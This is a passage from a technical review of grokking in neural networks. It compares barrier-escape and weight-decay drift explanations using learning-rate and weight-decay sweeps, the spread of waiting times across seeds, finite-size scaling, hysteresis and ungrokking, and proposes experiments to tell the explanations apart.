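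Failures at weak weight decay may instead come from stopping training too early. Truong and colleagues report no grokking at $\gamma=0.01$, but they stopped after 15,000 steps. If the norm had to fall about as far as it did at $\gamma=0.1$, the drift law would give a delay of about 100,000 steps. The squared norm had already fallen from 14,686 to 11,877, so these networks could have grokked with more training. More training would not help a network whose best state has zero weights.

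### Why changing the learning rate is not enough

Halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps a drift takes, because each step is half as long. An activated escape slows down both because the steps are shorter and because the temperature falls. An experimenter can separate the two effects by multiplying the number of steps by $\eta$. The product should be constant under the drift law with fixed norms, whereas its logarithm should grow linearly with $1/\eta$ under activated escape at fixed batch size.

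Truong and colleagues' learning-rate sweep, with batches of 512 and $\gamma=1$, fits neither prediction:

| $\eta$ | Mean grokking time | Time multiplied by $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 840 | 1.68 |
| 0.001 | 1,760 | 1.76 |
| 0.0005 | 5,280 | 2.64 |
| 0.0002 | 35,680 | 7.14 |
| 0.0001 | 100,350 | 10.04 |

They report that the times are proportional to $1/\eta$, with $R^2=0.92$. However, their fitted line gives negative times at the two highest learning rates, and the product in the last column rises sixfold instead of staying constant. This rise doesn't follow the pattern of extra slowing that an escape theory predicts. Between the third and fourth rows, $1/\eta$ increases by 3,000 and the product grows 2.7-fold. At that rate, the increase of 5,000 between the last two rows should multiply the product by about 5, but it grew only 1.4-fold. One of the five runs at the lowest learning rate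 did not finish, and counting it at the 200,000-step limit raises this growth only to 1.7-fold.

The learning rate can also change the memorisation time and the norm the network reaches, and either change could bend the curve. Ersoy and Wiesner also varied only $\eta$ for their Arrhenius fit in linear networks, so their fit has the same weakness. Varying momentum instead is no better, because momentum raises the temperature and can also speed up weight decay.

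### Adam's step size as a gate

Acharya and Dhakal (2026), in *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, propose that Adam itself holds the network back. Gradient descent can settle in a valley only if its curvature is below a limit set by the step size. For Adam, they write this condition as

$$h < \frac{2}{\eta}\left(\sqrt{v}+\epsilon\right),$$

where $h$ is the largest curvature, $v$ is a running average of the squared gradient and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In their account, the generalising solution lies in a sharp valley, and the network has to wait until $v$ is large enough for it to settle there.

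Their main evidence comes from addition modulo 41, where the curvature reached 721 times the initial limit, but that limit sets $v$ to zero, leaving only $\epsilon$. Delays of up to about 200,000 steps are also hard to explain by a slow build-up of $v$. At their settings, gradients from more than a few thousand steps earlier contribute little to Adam's running average, so $v$ can keep rising only if the gradients keep growing, and the theory would then have to explain that growth. The condition also implies that a lower learning rate should allow the transition sooner if $v$ stays the same, but lower learning rates lengthened the delay in the sweep above.

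Acharya and Dhakal also trained networks using SGD with added Gaussian noise, but these did not fully generalise within a million steps. They conclude that grokking requires the uneven noise of an adaptive optimiser. However, they trained on full batches, so the AdamW runs had no minibatch noise for the optimiser to shape. Their comparison also changed the optimiser and the noise at the same time. It used moduli of 23 and 67, although their AdamW networks showed the typical delay only for moduli between 29 and 59. In one set of runs, the added noise raised test accuracy to about 60–80%, above the noiseless SGD baseline. Chan and colleagues' noisy Adam runs also don't settle whether grokking requires uneven noise, because they did not keep the weight decay of the AdamW runs.

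### The missing batch-size experiment

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) comes closest to a direct test. It varied the batch size and the learning rate of part of the network on a small addition task, with only 45 examples in a full batch, and mapped the outcomes. At low learning rates, small batches led to grokking, while large batches led to prompt generalisation. Activated escape predicts the opposite, because smaller batches add noise, which should shorten the delay. But the map sorts runs into categories without measuring the delay. Song and Ye's small networks generalised without a delay when memorisation was the slower process, so a change in memorisation speed alone could move a run from one category to another.

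Other papers vary the batch size for different purposes. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025) trained networks on modular multiplication with batches of 256, 512 and 1,024 at two fixed learning rates, to check that its findings were robust. *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio* (2026) used several batch sizes on modular addition to study a signal in the first ten epochs. A sweep of $\eta/B$ would also miss any effect of batch order. *The Order Is The Message* attributes the whole delay in its experiment to that order.

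The best way to distinguish escape from drift would be to vary batch size or injected noise at fixed $\eta$ and $\gamma$ while timing memorisation and generalisation separately. None of these studies does this, and there appears to be no other sweep that does. A first test could run plain SGD from copies of one memorised network with batch sizes of 64, 128 and 256. If the barrier is five times the temperature at the smallest batch size, the delays should be in the ratio 1 to 150 to about 3 million under escape, but similar under drift. A second test could train full-batch copies with different amounts of injected noise.

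## Is the wait random or steady progress?

Researchers have not been able to tell from the average delay whether a memorising network drifts steadily towards generalisation or escapes over a barrier. Another test is how much the delay varies between training runs. It should vary widely if the network has to wait for a rare sequence of noise to push it over a barrier, but be about the same in every run if the network drifts steadily.

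### How much the waits should vary

Suppose a network sits behind a single barrier, as supercooled water does before it freezes. Little changes while it waits, and at each step it has the same small probability $p$ of crossing. The mean wait is $1/p$ steps, and the standard deviation is almost the same. One run in ten finishes within about a tenth of the mean wait, and one in ten takes more than 2.3 times the mean. The expected remaining wait doesn't depend on the time already spent waiting, so a network that has waited 10,000 steps still has, on average, as long to go as one that has just memorised its data.

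If the network has to cross $k$ equal barriers one after another, short and long waits partly cancel. Let each crossing take a mean time $m$ with standard deviation $m$. For independent crossings the means add and so do the variances, which gives a ratio of

$$\frac{\sqrt{k\,m^2}}{k\,m} = \frac{1}{\sqrt k}.$$

Five barriers crossed in sequence, one for each frequency in the network of Nanda and colleagues, would give a ratio of 0.45. If all five could be crossed in parallel and the wait ended with the last crossing, the ratio would be 0.53. A ratio of 0.1 would require 100 barriers in sequence.

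A drift driven by weight decay gives a narrow spread of delays because the starting norm affects the delay only through a logarithm. If the average network's squared norm has to fall tenfold, a network whose squared norm starts 10% higher takes only about 4% longer.

### The measured spread

In the weight-decay sweep by Truong and colleagues, with ten seeds per setting, the grokking times lay close together:

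| $\gamma$ | Mean grokking time | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12,700 | 1,229 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 4,900 | 539 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 3,150 | 320 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 2,100 | 374 | 0.18 |

These times include memorisation, which raises the mean without adding much to the spread. This makes little difference at $\gamma=0.1$, but at $\gamma=1$ memorisation takes up about half the total, so the ratio for the delay alone could be nearly 0.4. In a separate set of ten seeds at $\gamma=1$, however, the delays ranged from 800 to 1,400 steps, with a ratio just under 0.2. If each run were waiting to cross a single barrier, ten delays would be this close together about twice in a million attempts. On multiplication modulo 97, the standard deviation was about 7% of the delay over five seeds. All these runs used batches of 512, so minibatch noise was present but did not make the timing very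 random.

The spread was wider at low learning rates. With five seeds each, the ratio was 0.38 at $\eta=0.0005$ and 0.29 at 0.0002. At 0.0001 it was 0.18 among the four runs that finished. The fifth had not finished by its 200,000-step limit, and counting it at that limit raises the ratio to about 0.36. An escape theory predicts more variable timing as the noise weakens, because the wait at the barrier then takes up more of the run. Five seeds are too few to settle this, since a single barrier would give a ratio of 0.38 or less about 4% of the time.

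Opus and Lu (2026), in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, found a much wider spread. They trained 16 networks on the same 40% of the addition table modulo 113 and stopped each when its test accuracy had stayed at 99% or above for 1,000 epochs. The stopping times ranged from 4,372 to 26,838 epochs, with a mean of 11,525. They judged their main analysis, a comparison of the networks' weights, to be invalid, but the stopping times do not depend on it. With the final 1,000 epochs subtracted from each time, the range and mean put the ratio somewhere between 0.4 and 1. A fixed stretch of about 2,900 epochs followed by a random wait averaging 7,600 would fit these figures well, but so would other combinations.

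With another 30% of the table as training data, 11 of 16 networks reached 50% test accuracy between epochs 28,861 and 37,838. The other five had not generalised by epoch 40,000. A constant chance of success per epoch, starting early in training, cannot explain this pattern. At the rate that best fits the 11 successes, the probability of no successes in the first 28,860 epochs is about 1 in 7,000. The networks must have gone through a long preparation first, even if a random wait followed.

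Leaving out unfinished runs also biases the ratio downwards, because these runs have the longest waits. For a single barrier, dropping every wait longer than the mean would reduce the ratio from 1 to 0.67. Only three of Truong and colleagues' ten networks grokked at $\gamma=2$, so the ratio of 0.25 there is weak evidence about whether the wait is random.

### Why two seeds differ

A random seed usually sets the starting weights and the order of the batches, and sometimes also the choice of training examples. The variance between seeds therefore has two parts: the variance among runs that start from the same point, and the variance between the average waits of different starting points. Suppose every network waits behind a single barrier, but the mean wait differs between seeds, with a ratio of standard deviation to mean of $c$. The overall ratio is then

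$$\sqrt{1+2c^2}.$$

For random escape over a single barrier, the standard deviation of the waiting time divided by its mean is 1. Differences between seeds can only raise this ratio, so they cannot make a single barrier produce a narrow spread. A wide spread is harder to interpret because it could come from batch noise or from the starting weights.

The starting weights alone can make a large difference to the wait. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, trained 1,000 networks to decide whether two numbers between 0 and 47 have the same parity. All the networks had the same training examples and used full batches, so they differed only in their starting weights. After 10,000 epochs, 177 had reached a test accuracy of at least 95%.

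Žunkovič and Ilievski calculated whole distributions of grokking times for training without noise. In their simplest model, a classifier has one adjustable number, a threshold $b$, and labels every input above it as positive. The true classes lie on either side of zero, at least $\varepsilon$ away from it. If the threshold starts too high, it falls exponentially towards a final value $b_*$, which is the average training input divided by $1+\gamma$. The training error reaches zero when the threshold passes the lowest positive training example, at $\varepsilon+m$. The test error reaches zero when it passes $\varepsilon$. The time between the two is

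$$\Delta t = \frac{1}{1+\gamma}\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{m}{\varepsilon-b_*}\right).$$

Both $m$ and $b_*$ depend on which examples are in the training set. With $\gamma=0$, $\varepsilon=0.04$ and $m=0.1$, the delay is 1.25 if $b_*=0$ and 4.6 if $b_*=0.039$. If $b_*$ is above $\varepsilon$, the classifier never generalises perfectly. Training sets with $b_*$ just below $\varepsilon$ produce a tail of long delays, which falls off exponentially, as it would for escape over a barrier. An exponential tail across different training sets is therefore weak evidence for escape.

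In their second model, each class fills a ball in $D$ dimensions. With a very large training set, only the starting weights vary. The weight along the useful direction settles quickly, while the others shrink at the slower rate $r=\gamma+1/(D+2)$. Networks that start with small enough weights in the useless directions generalise during the fast phase, after a delay that depends on the start. For almost all the rest, the delay is the same:

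$$\Delta t = \frac{1}{2r}\,\ln\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\varepsilon^2-1},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the distance from the origin to the centre of each ball, in units of its radius. The paper prints fourth powers here, but its own conditions for zero error give squares. With $D=5$, $\gamma=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=2$, about 5% of networks generalise in the fast phase, and nearly all the others share a delay of 0.94. Žunkovič and Ilievski do not expect the exact numbers to carry over to real experiments, but they do expect the combination of a broad group and a narrow peak to appear there.

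### Progress that accuracy does not show

A narrow spread in waiting times across runs rules out a single rare event, but many small random events could also add up to a predictable wait. In the theory of Rubin and colleagues, each neuron has its own barrier. If hundreds of neurons crossed their barriers independently, the timing would vary little from run to run, but the network would change gradually during the plateau.

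Nanda and colleagues found such a gradual change in modular addition, where the network relied more and more on its five frequencies for thousands of epochs before test accuracy improved. Chou and colleagues obtained a similar result without knowing the final solution in advance. They measured feature quality in several ways, separately on training and test inputs. In most of their tasks and architectures, the training and test curves for these measures rose together, with correlations close to 1, although the correlations between training and test accuracy were often near zero or below. The features were therefore already improving for unseen inputs while the network still answered them incorrectly.

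Not every task shows early progress of this kind. Lin and Wang adapted Nanda and colleagues' measure to their parity task by keeping only the part of the output that follows the parity rule. The test loss of this part began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss, after a plateau of thousands of epochs. The parity pattern in the last hidden layer also stayed near zero until then. Another measure, from *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026), peaks roughly when generalisation begins, so it also gives little advance warning.

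The parity networks trained on full batches, so their long flat stretch in such measures can't have been a wait for a rare event produced by noise, although such a wait would look the same. Either the networks were making progress that these measures miss, or their weights were moving along a path on which the parity rule appears only near the end.

### Does high curvature mean a barrier?

Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, describes the plateau as metastable because of how the loss surface curves around the training path. Xu trained two-layer transformers on six operations modulo 97, and they grokked four. To measure curvature, Xu took gradient steps on two batches in both orders and compared the resulting weights. The order makes no difference on a surface with a constant slope.

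In all 12 runs that grokked at the main learning rate, the gap between the two end points began to grow 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%. It grew at least 500-fold on the four operations that the networks grokked and at most 47-fold on the other two. This is further evidence that the networks change before accuracy jumps. But such growth does not always lead to generalisation. Xu reports comparable growth in networks trained without weight decay, most of which did not grok.

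The measured curvature also does not show that there is a barrier. The attention weights moved mainly along one direction, and almost all of the curvature was perpendicular to the main directions of movement. Curvature of this kind is like the steep sides of a valley, which don't block movement along the floor. For the network to be held in a metastable state, the loss would have to rise in every direction that leads out.

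In one experiment, Xu weakened the part of the gradient that lay outside the 16 main directions of movement. Removing it completely prevented grokking in all 12 runs, and removing three quarters of it delayed grokking by 20–25%. When Xu used 16 random directions instead, only complete removal had much effect. Xu concludes that the specific directions matter, but the random control is weak because 16 random directions out of 290,000 contain almost none of the gradient. Partial removal therefore mostly shrinks the whole gradient evenly, and AdamW cancels that change.

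The other experiment tested more directly whether generalisation depended on a disturbance. From step 500 onwards, Xu kicked the weights at regular intervals, either along the measured curvature or in random directions. All 27 runs generalised at around 3,200 steps, no earlier than without kicks. However, the kicks may have been too small to cross a barrier. They were 50 to 500 times as long as a plain gradient step, but gradients were capped at length 1 and $\eta=0.001$, so no kick could be longer than 0.5. That is about the length of one AdamW step in which every weight moves by the full learning rate. Chan and colleagues brought generalisation forward with noise that had a length of about 4.6 each time they applied it.

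### Weight-decay pulses during the plateau

Lin and Wang disturbed the networks in a different way, by briefly changing the weight decay $\gamma$. Every 25 epochs along the plateau, they copied the complete state of training. In each copy they raised or lowered $\gamma$ slightly for 500 epochs, restored it, and recorded when the copy generalised. They made 239,260 copies from 70 runs on three tasks: the parity task, a second parity task in which only 3 of 50 bits matter, and addition modulo 67. All the runs used full batches.

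In one parity run, the network fitted its training data by epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy at around epoch 9,600. Pulses of stronger or weaker weight decay before epoch 5,000 shifted the time of generalisation in no consistent order, so extra weight decay could bring it forward or delay it. The effects became consistent from about epoch 5,000 to 5,500, while test accuracy was still at the level of guessing. Stronger weight decay then brought generalisation forward, weaker weight decay delayed it, and larger changes had larger effects. Across 30 parity runs, the shift in generalisation time became nearly proportional to the size of the pulse towards the end of the plateau.

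A steady process whose speed depends on weight decay would behave this way. If its speed were proportional to $\gamma$, raising $\gamma$ from 5 to 5.25 for 500 epochs would make generalisation happen 25 epochs earlier. However, the weights did not simply shrink during this process. In the parity task, their norm stayed within about 4% of its value at memorisation throughout the plateau, because the gradient enlarged them about as fast as weight decay shrank them.

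Lin and Wang also compared each copy with the undisturbed network, using the weights each had when it reached 95% test accuracy. They moved along the straight line between the two sets of weights and measured how far the test loss rose. In the parity task, it often rose a lot for early pulses but hardly at all for late ones, so late pulses affected the time of generalisation more than the solution the network reached. In modular addition, the rise was already small well before the timing became orderly.

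Lin and Wang kept only the parity runs with a plateau of at least 5,000 epochs and a sharp rise at the end. They applied no such selection to the 16 runs on modular addition, which gave particularly consistent results. The results on the three tasks therefore support steady progress in the later part of the plateau. The early part is harder to classify because small changes had unpredictable effects there even without noise, so batch noise could make waiting times vary even among networks that face no barrier.

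### Copies of one memorising network

Training copies of one memorising network, some with minibatches and some with full batches, would show whether generalisation needs noise. If 30 minibatch copies start with the same weights and the same running averages in the optimiser, and differ only in batch order, the spread in their waiting times would also show how random the wait is. If a single barrier holds the network, the standard deviation of the waiting times divided by their mean should be close to 1. If the network is drifting, all the copies should generalise at about the same time. With 30 copies, the sampling error in a ratio of 1 is about 0.18, small enough to tell the two cases apart.

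Starting a second set of copies from later in the plateau would test whether the remaining wait depends on the time already spent there. The average remaining wait would be the same as for the first set if the chance of a transition is constant at each step, but shorter by the time between the two starting points if progress is steady. Repeating the experiment with weaker noise would distinguish escape from sensitivity to small changes, because weaker noise should make an escape take far longer but need not change the average time along a sensitive path.

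Copying a training run is practical. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) restored the weights, the optimiser's state and the random-number generator, and reproduced the next update exactly. It used the copies to examine how networks lose their ability to generalise after grokking.

Chan and colleagues came closest to the full design on the plateau itself, using slightly disturbed copies of one full-batch network. But they compared the copies' weights rather than their waiting times, and the noise was too weak to affect when the copies generalised. Their strong-noise runs were trained separately rather than copied from a memorising network. Lin and Wang measured waiting times for copies of memorising networks, but they varied the weight decay and left out noise.

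Ersoy and Wiesner's escape experiments, with 50 seeds at each learning rate, could help show whether the wait is random or steady progress in linear networks. If all 50 runs at a given learning rate started from the same trapped network, the spread of their escape times would test the single-barrier account without an estimate of the barrier's height or the temperature.

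## Is there a sharp boundary, and can it be crossed both ways?

Waiting times show how a network leaves the memorising state. If an equilibrium explanation is right, the state in which networks end up should also change abruptly when a control parameter, such as the share of examples in the training set, passes a threshold. Transitions are always blurred in small systems, so one has to check whether the change keeps getting sharper as the system grows.

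### What changes as a system grows

Take a system with $d$ parts and two possible states, ordered and disordered. Let $f$ be the control parameter, in suitable units. Near a first-order transition at $f_c$, the probability of the ordered state is about

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d(f-f_c)}}.$$

$P$ rises from 10% to 90% over a range of 0.44 in $f$ when $d=10$, and over 0.044 when $d=100$. At $f_c$, $P$ is one half at every size, so the curves for different sizes cross there.

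Fluctuations also distinguish a transition from a crossover, a change that stays gradual even in a very large system. If the order parameter is 1 in the ordered state and 0 in the disordered one, its variance at $f_c$ is 1/4 at any system size, whereas the variance of an average over $d$ independent parts is proportional to $1/d$. Physicists multiply the variance by $d$ to get a susceptibility, whose peak keeps growing with system size at a transition but levels off at a crossover. They call this comparison between sizes finite-size scaling. Continuous transitions also have crossings and growing susceptibilities, so these signs alone don't show that a transition is first-order.

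### The modulus as system size

Bi and colleagues applied finite-size scaling to a two-layer transformer that learned addition modulo $p$. They used $p$ as the system size, rather than the network's width, because increasing $p$ enlarges the task without changing the model. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) instead compares networks of eight widths.

The control parameter was the fraction $f$ of the addition table in the training set. A first sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten fractions from 0.15 to 0.80. A second covered six primes from 149 to 397 and 11 fractions from 0.36 to 0.46. Bi and colleagues trained 50 networks per condition, all on the same examples but with different random seeds.

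Their order parameter describes the network's hidden representations of held-out examples. Let $s_j$ be the share of the variance along the $j$-th strongest direction. The spectral contrast is

$$m = \ln\frac{s_1+\dots+s_5}{s_6+s_7+\dots},$$

which is large when a few directions dominate. To find a crossing, they computed a version of the Binder cumulant, a standard measure of the shape of a distribution:

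$$U = 1-\frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\langle m^2\rangle^2},$$

where the brackets denote averages over seeds. $U$ is 2/3 if all the networks have the same nonzero contrast, and it falls as they spread out relative to their typical value. If the system has a transition, the curves of $U$ against $f$ should cross at about the same fraction for every $p$.

| | First sweep | Second sweep |
|---|---|---|
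| Fraction at the crossing | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| AIC advantage of growing over saturating fluctuations | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest $U$, extrapolated to infinite $p$ | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

The contrast curves became steeper as $p$ grew, and the crossings showed no significant drift with size within either sweep. Subtraction and multiplication also had crossings, at about 0.465 and 0.431. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) compares how well two models fit the peak fluctuation, each with two adjustable parameters. In one, the peak fluctuation grows as a power of $p$, and in the other it levels off. If each prime supplied one data point, the AIC differences mean that the model that levels off had 2.4 times the squared error of the power law in the first sweep and 16 times in the second.

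Bi and colleagues could not determine whether the transition is first-order. At the two largest primes, the lowest $U$ was negative, a common sign of a first-order transition. A mixture of two states can make $U$ negative. For example, $U$ is −0.67 if one network in five has a contrast of 1 and the others have 0. But such a mixture should also give the distribution of contrasts two peaks, and they found only one. The single peak doesn't count against Rubin and colleagues, whose competing minima belong to individual neurons. Bi and colleagues also tried to measure how fast the transition sharpens, but got exponents from 0.5 to 3.

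### Problems with the order parameter

The fluctuation test is hard to interpret because the contrast has no natural scale. Bi and colleagues multiply its variance by the number of seeds, which is always 50, rather than by the system size. In the two-state example, the variance alone stays at 1/4. If the variance grows with $p$, the typical size of the contrast may be growing too. Doubling every contrast would quadruple the variance without making the transition more abrupt. The saturating model is also narrow, because its formula, $1-e^{-bp}$, can never rise faster than in proportion to $p$. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't represent every possible crossover.

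The value of $U$ also depends on where the contrast's zero point lies. By its formula, the contrast is negative when the five leading directions hold less than half the variance, although Bi and colleagues treat it as always positive. If the contrasts had a bell-shaped distribution and their average passed through zero as $f$ increased, $U$ would dip to exactly zero at that point even without a transition. Adding a constant to every contrast would remove the dip. The sharpening of the curves is therefore more reliable than the values of $U$, and the negative minimum is weak evidence for a first-order transition.

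### A boundary in final states or a deadline?

Even a well-measured boundary may not be an equilibrium one. The fluctuations in this study are differences between training runs, whereas in the theory they come from a single distribution that noisy training settles into. There is no reason to expect AdamW, the optimiser used here, to settle into a Gibbs distribution. Bi and colleagues also stopped training after 40,000 steps and averaged the contrast over the last 1,000, a window in which a network on a long plateau would look stationary.

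A limit on training time can produce a sharp boundary by itself, because the time a network needs to generalize grows steeply as the dataset shrinks. In the permutation task of Power and colleagues, removing 1% of the table from the training data lengthened this time by 40–50%. If repeated runs also differ in timing by about 20%, the share of networks that generalize within the limit falls from 90% to 10% as 1.4% of the table is removed.

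Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* that larger tasks have more predictable timing, which would also make this boundary sharper as $p$ increases. They trained two-layer networks on modular addition with seven different moduli and measured when each reached 50% test accuracy. The standard deviation of this time, relative to its mean, fell roughly as $p^{-0.7}$, so doubling the modulus reduced it by about 40%. They used full batches, so batch noise played no part. Their control parameter was the training epoch, which they treat as an inverse temperature, and they note that a collection of seeds is not a Gibbs ensemble. Their result concerns a jump in time, but it shows that a transition can sharpen with system size under deterministic training.

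In the experiments of Bi and colleagues, changing $p$ changed the number of passes through the training set and the gradient noise as well as the task. They kept the batch size at 512 while the table grew as $p^2$. With 40% of the table as training data, 40,000 steps amount to about 18,000 passes through the training set at $p=53$ but only 325 at $p=397$. At $p=53$ a batch also contains almost half the training set, which cuts the variance of the gradient noise to a little over half its value at $p=397$, if the gradients of individual examples vary equally in both cases.

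The common crossing is also puzzling given Tian's result that a network needs a smaller share of the table as the modulus grows. Under his $p\ln p$ rule, that share falls fivefold as the modulus goes from 53 to 397. Both results could hold if larger tasks need a smaller share of the data in the long run but more data to finish within 40,000 steps.

Networks trained for longer do generalise at data fractions well below the crossing. For $p=113$, one of the moduli in the first sweep, Nanda and colleagues obtained grokking with 30% of the table. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, trained a similar one-layer transformer on 1,532 examples, or 12%. It reached a test accuracy of about 55% after 8 million epochs and 100% after 18 million. The architectures differ, but a network like this one would have counted as a failure if it had been trained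 for only 40,000 steps.

Boundaries in weight decay have the same problem. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, estimates a critical $\gamma$ of 0.0158 from 210 runs (95% confidence interval 0.011 to 0.020) and describes it as a threshold for a fixed length of training. At $\gamma=0.1$ the networks took about 1,090 epochs to grok. If the time grew as $1/\gamma$, it would reach 6,900 epochs at the estimated threshold. Kataria proposes that in fully connected networks the memorising solution is stable below a critical value near 1. But only 192 configurations in Kataria's sweep had $\gamma\ge1$, so at least 105 of its 297 successful runs grokked below that value.

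A map of final outcomes can have distinct regions without any temperature. In the full-batch runs of Pracher and colleagues, varying the learning rate and weight decay produced regions of memorisation and grokking, and another where networks fitted the training data and then lost the fit. One network in that last region reached 95% training accuracy but ended at 20%.

### Losing the rule on less data

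Varma and colleagues tested whether a boundary can be crossed in the opposite direction. In their terms, a circuit is a part of the network that produces its answers, and it is efficient if it gives confident answers with small weights. A memorising circuit has to store every new example, so its weights should grow with the training set, whereas a circuit that computes the rule does not need larger weights. Memorisation should therefore be more efficient below some critical dataset size, and weight decay should favour it there.

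The first experiment checked this cost directly. Networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorise, needed larger weights to reach the same confidence as the dataset grew, while networks that had learned the rule did not. This supports the idea that more data changes which solution is favoured, although the theory uses only the size of the weights and has no entropy or temperature.

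Varma and colleagues then trained networks on the whole addition table modulo 113 and continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was small enough, the networks kept perfect training accuracy but lost the rule, and accuracy on the removed examples fell almost to zero. They call this ungrokking. It required no new or contradictory examples and also occurred in many other modular arithmetic and permutation tasks.

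The final accuracy fell steeply as the retained dataset got smaller, and the curves for different weight decays almost coincided. The fall is therefore unlikely to be a result of training ending too early. If weight decay had still been slowly changing the networks when training stopped, those with stronger weight decay should have been further along. Bi and colleagues' boundary at $p=113$ did shift with weight decay, as it probably would if many runs had ended too early. But an equilibrium boundary could also shift with weight decay, so the shift alone doesn't tell us which explanation is right.

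All of these runs used full batches, so batch noise did not cause the networks to leave the generalising state. If a barrier keeps networks in that state when data are plentiful, it must disappear, or become too low to matter, once the dataset is small enough. Weight decay, which can move a network towards the rule, can then also move it back to memorisation.

The underlying change is also more gradual than the steep fall in accuracy suggests. At intermediate dataset sizes, networks ended with middling accuracy, and at a fixed weight norm their accuracy varied smoothly with dataset size. Varma and colleagues separated the outputs into a part that follows the trigonometric rule and a remainder. The ratio between the two changed steadily over six orders of magnitude, so the networks seem to contain a mixture of both solutions. These experiments used a single modulus, as did the entropy map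 of Zhang and colleagues, so neither shows whether the change would become a jump in larger systems.

### What a return journey would show

To test for hysteresis, an experimenter would slowly raise the dataset size or weight decay while training one network, then slowly lower it again. If the network switches at different values on the way up and on the way down, it can be in two different states at the same setting between those values. At least one of them can't be the equilibrium state, because equilibrium doesn't depend on the starting point. The absence of hysteresis wouldn't rule out an equilibrium transition, because continuous transitions have none and discontinuous ones may show none if the barrier between the states is low.

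Hysteresis does not prove there is a barrier either, because slow drift also causes a lag. Suppose some property of the network approaches its favoured value at the rate $2\gamma$, like the imbalance in the two-weight network, and the experimenter moves that value at a steady speed $r$. The property then trails by $r/(2\gamma)$, so the upward and downward curves lie $r/\gamma$ apart, and halving the sweep speed halves this gap.

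With a barrier and no noise, however, the gap remains no matter how slow the sweep is. Noise lets the network cross earlier, but the wait grows exponentially with barrier height divided by temperature, so a sweep ten times slower lets it cross barriers only $2.3\,T$ higher. The gap would therefore shrink only gradually as the sweep slows, and stronger noise would also narrow it. A glass can also respond differently to heating and cooling, and its two curves also move closer together when the changes are slower. Because a shrinking gap fits both explanations, the spread of waiting times would be needed to distinguish a glass's relaxation from escape over a single barrier.

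If grokking is a change from lazy to rich training, it may not reverse. A network that has learned useful features has no general tendency to go back to its random starting features. It could keep the learned features because nothing pushes it away from them, even without a barrier.

Varma and colleagues' results contain signs of hysteresis. Networks trained from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples, while networks that had already learned the rule still had that accuracy after retraining on only 800 to 1,000. On the same amount of data, networks trained from random weights also ended with a higher training loss than the retrained ones, so they had stopped, or become very slow, in a state that fitted the data less well. However, weight decay also penalises large weights, so the training loss alone doesn't show which state was favoured overall.

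It is unclear how much of this gap would remain after longer training. The network that generalised on 1,532 examples also started from random weights, so the upper figure of 2,000 is not a fixed limit. Many runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they improved, and Varma and colleagues expect that more runs would have generalised with more time. Comparing the two kinds of starting point after progressively longer runs would show whether the gap closes.

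The closest experiment on weight decay ($\gamma$) tests only one direction. Xu (2026), in *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, trained small transformers to track how deeply brackets are nested. The transformers grokked with $\gamma=1$ but never with $\gamma=0$. Xu then continued training a grokked network with different weight decays. With $\gamma=0$, its accuracy was 97.3%, compared with 98.2% when $\gamma$ stayed at 1, and its weight norm grew to 40.4 instead of 15.3.

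The outcome at $\gamma=0$ therefore depended on where training started, but this would also happen if the weights drifted without a barrier. In the two-weight network, every pair with $uv=1$ stays fixed without weight decay, whether or not it gives the right test answers. A more informative experiment would lower $\gamma$ to a small positive value and train for many times $1/(\eta\gamma)$ steps.

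No one appears to have published a full sweep in both directions on a grokking task. Ersoy and Wiesner trapped linear networks by changing weight decay, but those networks had not memorised their data. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) predicts that lowering weight decay will produce hysteresis, with a jump in the network's representations, but leaves the experiment to future work.

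A slow downward sweep of weight decay would need control runs, because networks can stop generalising even when every setting stays the same. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports networks that grokked without weight decay and lost their test accuracy after about ten million steps. A small amount of weight decay kept the accuracy stable. Verma's transformers were trained with weight decay, but 4 of 20 still failed to keep their accuracy over 20,000 epochs. Copies kept at the original setting would show whether lowering weight decay caused the loss or it would have happened anyway.

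## Loss plateaus and sudden skills outside grokking

Language models see most of their training text only once, so they don't first memorise it as a grokking network does, and their loss on new text is about the same as their training loss. Their loss can still plateau and then drop suddenly. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) call this abrupt learning and distinguish it from grokking.

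The explanations of grokking partly apply here too. A barrier could keep a network on a plateau whether or not it has memorised anything. An equilibrium transition could happen within a single run, because the number of examples $n$ here grows with every step. But a simpler explanation for many plateaus may be that the weights are close to a saddle, where the loss is flat but decreases in at least one direction.

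### The wait at a saddle

Suppose the weights lie a small distance $x$ from a saddle along a downhill direction. The slope there is proportional to $x$, so $x$ grows at a constant relative rate $r$. Starting from $x_0$, it reaches size 1 after a time

$$t = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{1}{x_0}.$$

With $r=1$ and $x_0=0.001$, this is 6.9 units of time, or 690 steps at $\eta=0.01$. For the first two thirds of that time, $x$ stays below 0.1 and the loss, which changes with $x^2$, hardly moves. Starting a thousand times closer to the saddle only doubles the time.

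Noise also matters much less at a saddle than at a barrier. Langevin noise at temperature $T$ quickly pushes $x$ to a size of about $\sqrt{T/r}$, which is 0.001 if $T$ is one millionth. Halving the temperature then lengthens the wait by about 5%, whereas at a barrier with a height five times the original temperature, the wait grows about 150-fold.

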